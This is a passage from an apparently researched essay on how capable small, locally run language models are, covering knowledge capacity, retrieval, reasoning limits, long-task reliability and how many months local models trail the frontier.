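The first version of the study drew attention for its estimates of the size of closed models, which it inferred from their scores using the relationship between score and size in open models. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, and found serious errors. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected the answer "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several well-cited people share.

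They also found an undisclosed step in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. Small models often guess, so many should have scored below zero on the hard tiers. The paper said it kept negative tier scores, but the code raised them to zero. That raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, so each extra point at the top corresponded to far more parameters. Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

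Bojie Li then revised the study, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 flawed questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate depends too heavily on the scoring rule to be reliable.

The flat trend over time held up far better. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the fit with and without the floor, allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and left out the reference models. In every version the monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero, well below what the densing law implies.

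More frequent refusals probably don't explain the flat trend. If newer models knew more but declined to answer more often, the revised test would hide the improvement, because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. But the first version penalized wrong answers and not refusals, which rewards caution, and its trend was just as flat, at −0.0010 a month.

Bojie Li argues that the flat trend falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence accept only that open-weight models of a given size have not got better at recalling facts about obscure people, places and institutions. They consider the densing law suspect for other reasons, but they point out that it was never meant to cover factual recall, and that scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval did improve at a fixed size. The narrower reading is right. The trend shows that abilities do not all get denser at the same rate, but it does not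 contradict the measured progress in reasoning and coding.

A flat trend can't prove there is a ceiling, either. Developers may have had little reason to work on obscure facts, which add almost nothing to the benchmark scores they advertise. If they filtered out more of the useless text and repeated rare facts more often, their models would probably recall more at the same size. The case for a ceiling rests on the counting argument and the capacity experiments, and the flat trend shows that ordinary progress hasn't increased how many obscure facts a model of a given size recalls.

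### Depth in one field

A limit on the total number of facts a model can hold limits its breadth, but a developer can still fill a small model with knowledge of one subject. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Los Alamos National Laboratory with inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers compress a capsule of fuel. They took an open model with 49 billion parameters, which just fits on a 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, and trained it further on about 1.3 million scientific documents, or 17 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on about a million questions with worked answers.

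The literature of one field would use little of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's guess about Wikipedia and textbooks comes to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At that rate, 17 billion tokens would contain around 9 billion bits, which at 2 bits per parameter would fill less than a tenth of the model. Training on the documents once would not store the rarer facts in the parameters, but a developer could repeat or rewrite the documents.

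The specialized model, Prospero, scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the model it was fine-tuned from on 250 questions written by fusion researchers. Frontier models with no special training still scored highest. The experiment is an imperfect test of stored facts, because better reasoning may account for much of the gain. More than four-fifths of the fine-tuning questions were about general mathematics and science, and Prospero improved on every type of question, including calculations and derivations.

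As an intermediate version of the model was trained on more fusion papers, its score on general science questions fell, mainly because it left more of them unanswered. Broader fine-tuning restored the score.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can find when needed. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The collection, like a lookup table, can be stored on a disk. Retrieval can also restore access to facts that a developer removed from the training data as hazardous.

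Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers and other sources. They split it into 256-word passages and used a small encoder model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. The encoder does the same to each question, and the software finds the passages with the closest lists. It first searches a compressed index in memory, then compares the best candidates again using more exact lists from a stronger encoder. The language model then reads the top few passages followed by the question.

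With ten passages per question, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 39.8 to 53.1 on MMLU-Pro and from 46.9 to 55.9 on competition mathematics. The mathematics result shows that passages can supply methods as well as facts. Lyu and colleagues removed text that closely matched the test questions, which makes it less likely that the model simply copied answers. The collection worked at least as well as Google Search. Searching a local collection also leaves no record outside the machine, so no search company can see what the user looks up.

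The full index needs 456 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a smaller collection of only educational texts provided more than half of the full gain on MMLU-Pro, raising the score to 47.4. Someone interested in a single subject would need even less.

Small models differ greatly in how well they use web search. In a preliminary experiment with French trivia, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two models a web search tool. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 51% to 63%, probably because the newer model writes better search queries.

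*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found much worse results with older models of up to 7 billion parameters. On questions the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't answer alone, it gave the correct answer only 14.6% of the time when given a passage that contained it. With a passage, it also got wrong 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without one. Most often, the models produced text that had little to do with the passage.

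Several features of that experiment make small models look worse than they are. Pandey required answers to match exactly, and more lenient scoring would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also selected passages by searching for the words of the answer, so some may have contained the right words without answering the question. The collection covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and most of the passages it returned were irrelevant. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.5 points in Pandey's test, though it had gained a lot from the large collection that Lyu and colleagues built. Poor retrieval can clearly do more harm than good, but retrieval doesn't always do harm.

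Training can fix part of the problem. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small models search less often than large ones, even though they hold fewer facts, and make up answers instead. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on examples from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only those in which the teacher had looked everything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the small model's score rose from 42.3 to as much as 58.2. That matched the score of an 8-billion-parameter model without this training and came close to the teacher's 60.3.

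The small model did best when it always searched. When it answered from memory on just the 5% of queries where it was most confident, its score fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on how it had learned to search, while the teacher's fell by only 0.3. Apparently, a model that stores few facts is also bad at predicting which questions it can answer from memory.

On harder searches, where each result determines what to look for next, the gap remained wide. The trained small model scored at most 10 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the teacher scored 21, and about 25 on the Frames test, where the teacher scored 37. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues took questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave the evidence it had found to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%, but it still failed on a quarter of the questions despite having all the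 necessary facts.

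## Is there a limit to the reasoning a small model can do?

Nobody has found a limit on reasoning as firm as the one on stored facts. Each new fact takes up space, but one procedure can solve any number of problems, and a small model can carry out a long procedure by writing down its steps. But larger models tend to make fewer mistakes per step, so they can finish longer tasks. A small model's errors may therefore hold it back long before any theoretical limit does.

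### One pass through the network

Adding 300-digit numbers follows the same rules as adding 3-digit ones but takes more steps. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Larger models have only a few more layers. In a later study in the same series as the one on fictional biographies, Allen-Zhu used 24 layers for models with 1.3 billion parameters and 32 for models with 8 billion.

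Tracking the order of five cups through a list of swaps shows why this matters. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 100 swaps to 7 rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is right, every such network fails once the list is long enough.

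This limit also applies to the largest frontier models, and adding parameters is a poor way around it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that to escape the limit, a network of fixed depth would probably have to widen faster than any polynomial in the input length. Increasing the depth slightly as the input grows is enough to solve problems that a fixed-depth network probably can't.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers. The problems were like the one with the cups and had 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote down the running result after each move solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased that text before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models that answered immediately solved only short problems, though those with more layers solved longer ones.

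The theory does not predict when a real model will fail. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 32 layers would be enough for billions of swaps, but trained models fall far short of that. Allen-Zhu gave models three statements like "Ann was born in 1987" and three like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on at least a trillion tokens. Guessing among the three years gives the right answer a third of the time, and no model reliably did better without writing out its reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

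*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured the length of the tasks that models can solve without written reasoning. It found that this length doubles about once a year and depends on a model's parameter count. Progress has been much faster when models can write out their reasoning and use tools. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days, which is almost a sevenfold increase each year. The two studies use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most recent progress on long tasks has not come from improvements in what models can do without written reasoning.

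### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model with 32 layers that writes 6,000 tokens therefore applies 192,000 layers in sequence. A longer chain takes more time but uses the same parameters.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the simple theoretical computers that mathematicians use to define computation. Leaving out small factors, their result is

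TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here n is the length of the input, t is the number of written steps, and TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in t steps. The first part means that a suitable transformer can solve in t written steps anything a Turing machine can solve in t steps. The second part means that in t written steps it can't solve anything that would take a Turing machine much more than t² + n² steps.

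A chain of written steps adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough for problems like the cups. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, confirms that a transformer with unlimited written steps can imitate any Turing machine. Some Turing machines can run any program given to them as input, so in principle one small transformer could follow any procedure written in its prompt. In theory, then, small models have no ceiling of this kind. But the parameters in these proofs are chosen by hand, and the proofs don't show that training would find them.

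Real local models depend heavily on the reasoning they write out. In one experiment, He and colleagues had open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters work through competition mathematics problems, then erased the finished reasoning before the models gave a final answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. By the end, the written reasoning usually contains the answer, and the model can find it whatever order the sentences are in. The test may somewhat exaggerate the dependence, because these models were trained to reason in writing. A model trained to answer immediately might do better without written reasoning.

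Written steps may also help because each step is easier to predict than the whole answer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives this explanation and cites theoretical work which argues that models with a chain of thought need fewer parameters for the same task. The paper also found that longer reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on the hardest competition problems in its tests.

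Some tasks gain nothing from a chain of thought. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a list. Every model whose limit they could measure eventually miscounted; the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. They also compared 77 models with and without reasoning. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a written note helps only if the model can find the place in the text it refers to, and identical items give it no way to tell one place from another. Larger models tended to count further, but size did not fully explain the differences. An agent with access to the file could count the items with a one-line program, so the result matters mainly for work that is just as hard to keep track of and that no program can do.

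Models can also use more computation by attempting the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. At 120 tokens per second and 6,000 tokens per attempt, those attempts take about 17 minutes on a gaming card. If there is no way to check answers, the user can pick the most common one, but that helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

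### How much size still matters

The estimates for 13-billion-parameter models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 94% on hard mathematics and 52% on MMLU-Pro, come from an equation for how the 98th-percentile score depends on size and release date:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

q is that high score, x is the logarithm of the parameter count, t is the release date, and φ is a smooth trend over time. g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones, so the effect of size is β at first and β + θ later. The logit of a score is ln(q/(1 − q)), which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

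| Test | 13-billion-parameter models, earliest date | Latest date | Effect of size at the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.47 |

Models of this size have clearly improved far more in mathematics than on the knowledge test. But the last column shows that size still matters in mathematics, where it affects the odds of a correct answer more than it does on MMLU-Pro. The gap in mathematics scores looks small mainly because a model at 94% has little left to gain. A harder mathematics test would probably separate small and large models again.

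The study also gives a reason to doubt that small models will keep improving in mathematics without more training. Among newer releases, the best mathematics scores rose mainly for models trained with a lot of computation, and there was little sign of improvement for models trained with less. Developers can use that much computation on a small model by training it on more text, but each addition of text helps less than the last.

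Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, avoided the saturation problem by using tasks that they could make as long as they liked. They tested five of DeepSeek's distilled students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on adding lists of numbers, checking that brackets match, finding whether a string has an odd number of ones, and looking up an item by its position. Each task had up to 500 items, and the models could write out their reasoning. The researchers fitted this curve to the chance of a correct answer:

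p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

n is the number of items, p₀ is the chance of success on a trivially short problem, and p∞ is the chance on a very long one. ν sets how quickly performance declines, so a higher ν means that the model can solve longer problems. In addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If p₀ is close to 1 and p∞ close to 0, the smallest model gets half its sums right at 18 numbers and the largest at about 250.

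Across the five models, ν grew in proportion to parameters to the power of 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters let a model add lists about 1.6 times as long. If the same rule held far beyond 70 billion parameters, a model with a trillion could add lists about 11 times as long as one with 30 billion. That is a substantial advantage, but it would take about 33 times as many parameters.

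Larger models did not reach correct answers in noticeably fewer tokens. On problems it can solve, a small model can therefore save time, because it writes each token faster and doesn't need a longer chain of reasoning. These results come from one family of models, built on two base designs, and from four simple tasks. Laber and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 75,000 tokens. A small model that could write and run a program would solve all four tasks easily.

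### Very small networks that solve puzzles

Some researchers think that useful reasoning needs far fewer parameters than any current local model has. Their best experimental evidence is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) described in *Less is More*. It has 7 million parameters, about four thousand times fewer than a typical model for a gaming graphics card. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in a competition for solving abstract puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

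The network has only two layers but reuses them. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working values. In each cycle, it updates the working values six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Three cycles take 21 passes through the two layers, or 42 layers in sequence. The network can run all three cycles 16 times, for a total of 672 layers. Its intermediate results are lists of numbers, rather than words as in a chain of thought.

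Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a version with 5 million parameters on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that kept it valid. This version solved 87.4% of 423,000 new puzzles. The 7-million-parameter version did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
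|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Doubling the number of layers with a similar amount of computation lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted the small training set. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) later simplified the design and raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4 points, but the ARC-AGI-2 score by only 0.5. The paper also cites a related network that solves 99.9% of the hard Sudokus.

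However, each network is trained for one kind of puzzle and can't read a question or write a sentence. An ordinary program of a few hundred lines can solve any Sudoku, so it isn't surprising that a few million parameters are enough. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) also found that much of the ARC-AGI result depends on the testing procedure. The network answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and the final answer is chosen by vote. Without this procedure, the score fell from 40% to 29.25%.

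The network also receives a learned identifier for each puzzle. Replacing it with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero, so it is unclear how the network would handle a new puzzle without an identifier. On ARC-AGI, repetition mattered less than the design suggests. The network already scored 38.25%, close to its final score, after the first of four rounds of updates. Deep repetition may matter more for Sudoku.

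Repeating layers could still help language models, since it adds depth without adding parameters. Other small design changes also help at a fixed size. Allen-Zhu let each layer draw information directly from the three preceding tokens, which added less than 0.2% to the parameter count. With this change, a three-billion-parameter model's score on BabiLong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through long texts, rose from 42.4 to 49.4. Gains like these show that the current transformer design does not set the limit on what a model of a given size can do.

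### A cognitive core, and the brain

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested separating reasoning from knowledge in language models. His "cognitive core" would be a model with a few billion parameters that gives up most encyclopedic knowledge and relies on tools and searches for facts. On this view, today's models are large mainly because they memorise so much of the web. If so, a developer could remove most of the parameters and lose little reasoning ability.

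Knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate, though. A model can't choose a method or search for a theorem without some knowledge that it exists. Small models also search poorly when each result determines what to look for next. A cognitive core would need enough knowledge of every field to form good queries about it, and nobody has measured how many parameters that takes.

People often cite the human brain as proof that general reasoning doesn't require vast storage. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, based on how much people retained in memory experiments. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 500 million parameters could store that much. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, argues that human-level AI could run on modest hardware because a computer would need to run the brain's learning method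 efficiently, not simulate every neuron.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At only one bit each, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, which is 100,000 times Landauer's estimate and far more than fits in a home computer's memory. Landauer measured what people could recall or recognise, which leaves out much of what the brain learns, such as how to see, move and speak. But the synapse count may greatly overstate the storage that reasoning needs, because the brain probably stores much of its information redundantly. The two estimates are too far apart to show how large a model with human-level reasoning has to be.

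Even if Landauer's figure is right, a brain doesn't show that today's training methods can produce an equally compact model. Allen-Zhu argues more generally that what a model can learn through training matters far more than what it could represent in principle. Transformers can in principle link Bob's birth year to Ann's, but 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens of good web text could not do it reliably in one pass. Allen-Zhu's remedy is to include reasoning examples early in training, so the problem may lie more in the data than in the size of the models. The brain is a reason not to assume a low permanent ceiling, but it is little help in predicting how capable local models will be in the next few years.

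### Errors over long tasks

Work such as writing software or breaking into a network takes many steps, so small errors compound, as they may have done in the heavily quantized models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, starts from the simplest model of this. If every step has the same chance of error, ε, and no error can be fixed, the chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − ε)^n

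| Error per step | Score on a one-step test | Steps at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 14 |
| 2% | 98% | 34 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 |

A large model with a 0.5% error rate would score only 1.5 points higher on a short test than a small model with a 2% error rate, but it could complete tasks four times as long. Short benchmarks can therefore make local models look closer to the frontier than they are. For the same reason, a small improvement in a local model's accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. The decline that Laber and colleagues measured has the same shape, as if the smallest model made a mistake on about one number in 26 and the largest on one in 364.

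*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how well models carry out steps when they are given the plan and the facts they need. Larger models completed many more steps than small ones, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single step. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the text contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but writing out the reasoning reduced it.

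Long tasks can be easier than the simple formula predicts if an agent finds and fixes its mistakes, for example by running a test, or harder if it builds on them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found mostly the second pattern. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from their first error. Larger open models tended to be more reliable per step, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation.

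The gap was wider in *Staying on Task* (2026), which gave models long, repetitive jobs such as sorting lists of random identifiers. At 128,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model completed 41 of 240 tasks, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters completed 11, and a Qwen model with 35 billion, the only one of the three that would fit on a gaming card, completed 2. The models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items, which suggests they could follow the procedure but failed to copy the input accurately. An ordinary program would do such a job perfectly, so the scores measure sustained accuracy more than useful work.

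Size does not guarantee reliability, either. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.22 on long tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, scored zero. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents did much worse on long software tasks than on short ones, but extracted information from documents equally well at both lengths. A local model is therefore most likely to keep up with a larger one on tasks made up of many separate pieces, where an error in one does not affect the next.

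## How far do local models trail the frontier, and is the gap closing?

On general benchmarks, the best models that fit on a gaming card score about as well as the frontier did 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025, and rough estimates from 2026 scores fall close to the same range. Local models are therefore improving about as fast as the frontier, but they aren't clearly catching up. They are probably further behind in real work than on benchmarks.

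### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that Nvidia's top gaming card could hold at 4 bits per parameter. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, after leaving room for an 8,000-token conversation. It then collected scores for the best open-weight models below the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

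| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 |

The first three results overlap, because the index included both of the other tests. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, because developers can't train a model on questions that users haven't asked yet, though they can train it to please voters.

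For a single model, the lag depends on what counts as matching the frontier. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. The first frontier model in Epoch AI's data to do at least as well was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% in December 2024, so the lag was 7.3 months. But a difference of a few points may be due to chance. If scores within five points of the frontier count as matching it, EXAONE's score would have matched the frontier until late March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

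A third rule measures the time from a frontier model's release until a local model matches its full score. By that rule, the lag behind o1 was already eight months in August 2025 and still growing, because no local model in the data had reached o1's score of 75%.

### Open-weight models of any size

Epoch AI has also measured the lag for open-weight models of any size, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly longer lag for January to May 2026.

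For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. If they had required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months instead of four. The one-month increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers only five months.

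Both figures understate the lag for home users, because the best open-weight models are far too large to run at home. In August 2026 the best ones included GLM-5.2, with about 750 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, they would need roughly 375 GB and 850 GB of memory.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may be too low even for models of that size. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models. When a company holds one back, the public frontier advances more slowly and the measured lag shrinks, even though the true gap has grown.

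### Two estimates for 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the gaming-card study in 2026, but published scores allow rough estimates. On the Capabilities Index, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from February 2026 scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. By the same strict rule, the best open-weight models of any size were six months behind on average. The Qwen score has a wide margin of error, from 141 to 151, so the model may have matched GPT-5, which is almost four months newer than o3.

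The other estimate uses Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it came within one point of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also equalled GPT-5.6 Luna, a current OpenAI model. But Luna was well below the frontier, and the lag runs from the first model to reach a given level, so equalling Luna does not show that there was no lag.

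yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched open-weight models to the first proprietary model with the same score, and paired GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, from March. Qwen3.8 27B scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2, so it was probably at least five months behind.

Qwen3.8 27B is also the best recent evidence of progress at a fixed size. It scored 14 points higher than its April predecessor, which also has 27 billion parameters and scored 38 on the same version of the index. That gain took under four months and gives no sign that models of this size are levelling off.

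Some of that gain comes from longer reasoning. The model-hosting company Qubrid lists Artificial Analysis scores for Qwen3.8 27B of 52 at its highest reasoning setting, 44 at medium and 35 with reasoning turned off. The highest setting is slow on home hardware. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. It wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning first and took 21 minutes in total, at about 20 tokens per second.

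### Progress on an unchanged laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, from Hugging Face, tracks the progress of models that write at least five tokens per second on a laptop, but does not compare them to the frontier. It reports a rise from 10 to 47 points in 24 months, which it describes as a doubling every 10.7 months.

The choice of models affects the shape of that curve. Llama 3.3 70B, the pick for March 2025, scored 14, although the previous model had scored 16 and still ran on the same laptop. The series also left out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released that month. In Epoch AI's data, which uses an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48 and Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 26. Including QwQ-32B would probably have shown steadier progress instead of a flat year followed by a jump.

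The article extrapolates to a score of about 75 by May 2027, but its own doubling time would give 102, on a scale that ends at 100. Adding points at the past average rate would give about 66. Neither method is a reliable forecast, because a doubled score doesn't mean that ability has doubled.

jhammant, in *The LLM Time Machine*, found the same direction of progress on a single test. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro shrank from 72 billion to 27 billion parameters. Over the same period its MMLU-Pro score rose from 71 to 86, and its speed rose from 8 to 22 tokens per second.

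### Months, points and shares of tasks

People describe the gap in months, in index points or as the share of tasks that a local model can do. These measures can move in opposite directions. The first two have a simple relationship:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × frontier progress in points per month

If the frontier starts improving twice as fast and local models still reach each new ability six months later, the gap in points doubles.

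Epoch AI's scores for models with about 30 billion parameters show the two measures diverging:

| Best model of about 30 billion parameters | Its score | Best frontier score at the time | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 26 | 43 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 | 53 | 68 | 15 | 5.9 |

The gap shrank by two points while the lag grew by almost two months. Gaps in points also depend on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* page now lists the model at 20 instead of 52.

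*Intelligence Per Watt* measured the share of about a million standalone questions that local models could answer successfully. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best local model succeeded on 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. For the chat prompts, success meant that an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which is a lower standard than matching the frontier.

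The choice of models probably exaggerates the last increase. *Intelligence Per Watt* used Llama-3.1-8B for 2024 and gpt-oss-120B for 2025, which has about 15 times as many parameters and doesn't fit on a gaming graphics card. The paper also reports a figure of 88.7%, but this counts a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right. To match that result, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask for each question.

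The best single local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 64.9% of general reasoning problems. Progress was slowest on the hardest reasoning problems.

Local models may come to answer nearly all everyday questions while still trailing the frontier by the same number of months, because frontier models now improve mostly on harder work. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was not much better for questions about cooking, fitness and cars, but was much better for difficult software engineering. The lag in months is usually the most useful measure for regulators, because it is how long they have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears at the frontier.

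### What users report

Benchmark scores can make a local model look closer to the frontier than it feels in use. Ellis compares Qwen3.6 27B with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, where they scored 77.2% and 88.6%. Qwen failed on 22.8% of the tasks, twice as many as Opus, which failed on 11.4%.

The benchmark also uses problems from open-source Python projects, while Ellis's company writes distributed systems in the language Go. Ellis found the local model useful enough to cover the cost of its graphics card within two or three months, but still doesn't trust it to work unsupervised.

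Other experienced users are more positive, though mostly about smaller jobs. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026), who had been disappointed by earlier local models, calls this model the first that makes sense as a general intelligence. Georgi Gerganov, who created the popular llama.cpp software for running models at home, says he uses the same model almost daily for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

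The largest open-weight models have a similar problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

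These are impressions from a few users, most of them programmers, and they can't show how many months local models trail the frontier. But they are consistent with the evidence that small differences in accuracy per step become large differences over a long task.

### Forecasts

Many forecasts of when a home computer will match today's frontier depend on two numbers, the ratio of model sizes and the time it takes for the required size to halve:

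months = halving time × log₂(size of large model ÷ size of small model)

If the densing law's halving time of 3.5 months holds, an ability that now needs 1 trillion parameters would fit in 30 billion after about 5.1 halvings, or 18 months. In mid-2026, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) cited the same law in predicting that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months.

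Past cases suggest a slower rate than the densing law predicts. Osman says that by March 2026, Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models had surpassed Llama 3 405B, which dates from summer 2024. That is a 15-fold reduction in parameters in about 21 months, or one halving every 5.4 months, while the densing law predicts it would take 14 months. The true rate may be faster, because another small model may have passed Llama earlier.

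| Size reduction | Months at 3.5 per halving | Months at 5.4 per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 744 billion to 30 billion (GLM-5.2) | 16 | 25 |
| 1 trillion to 30 billion | 18 | 27 |
| 3 trillion to 30 billion | 23 | 36 |
| 10 trillion to 30 billion | 29 | 45 |

The investor Andrew Chen suggested in July 2026 that consumer cards could run a model equivalent to Fable 5 in 2028 or 2029, and put the reduction needed at about 100-fold. The third row gives the same years, with mid-2028 at the faster rate and mid-2029 at the slower one. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Fable 5, so the 100-fold figure is a guess. If the model had 10 trillion parameters, the date at the slower rate would be early 2030.

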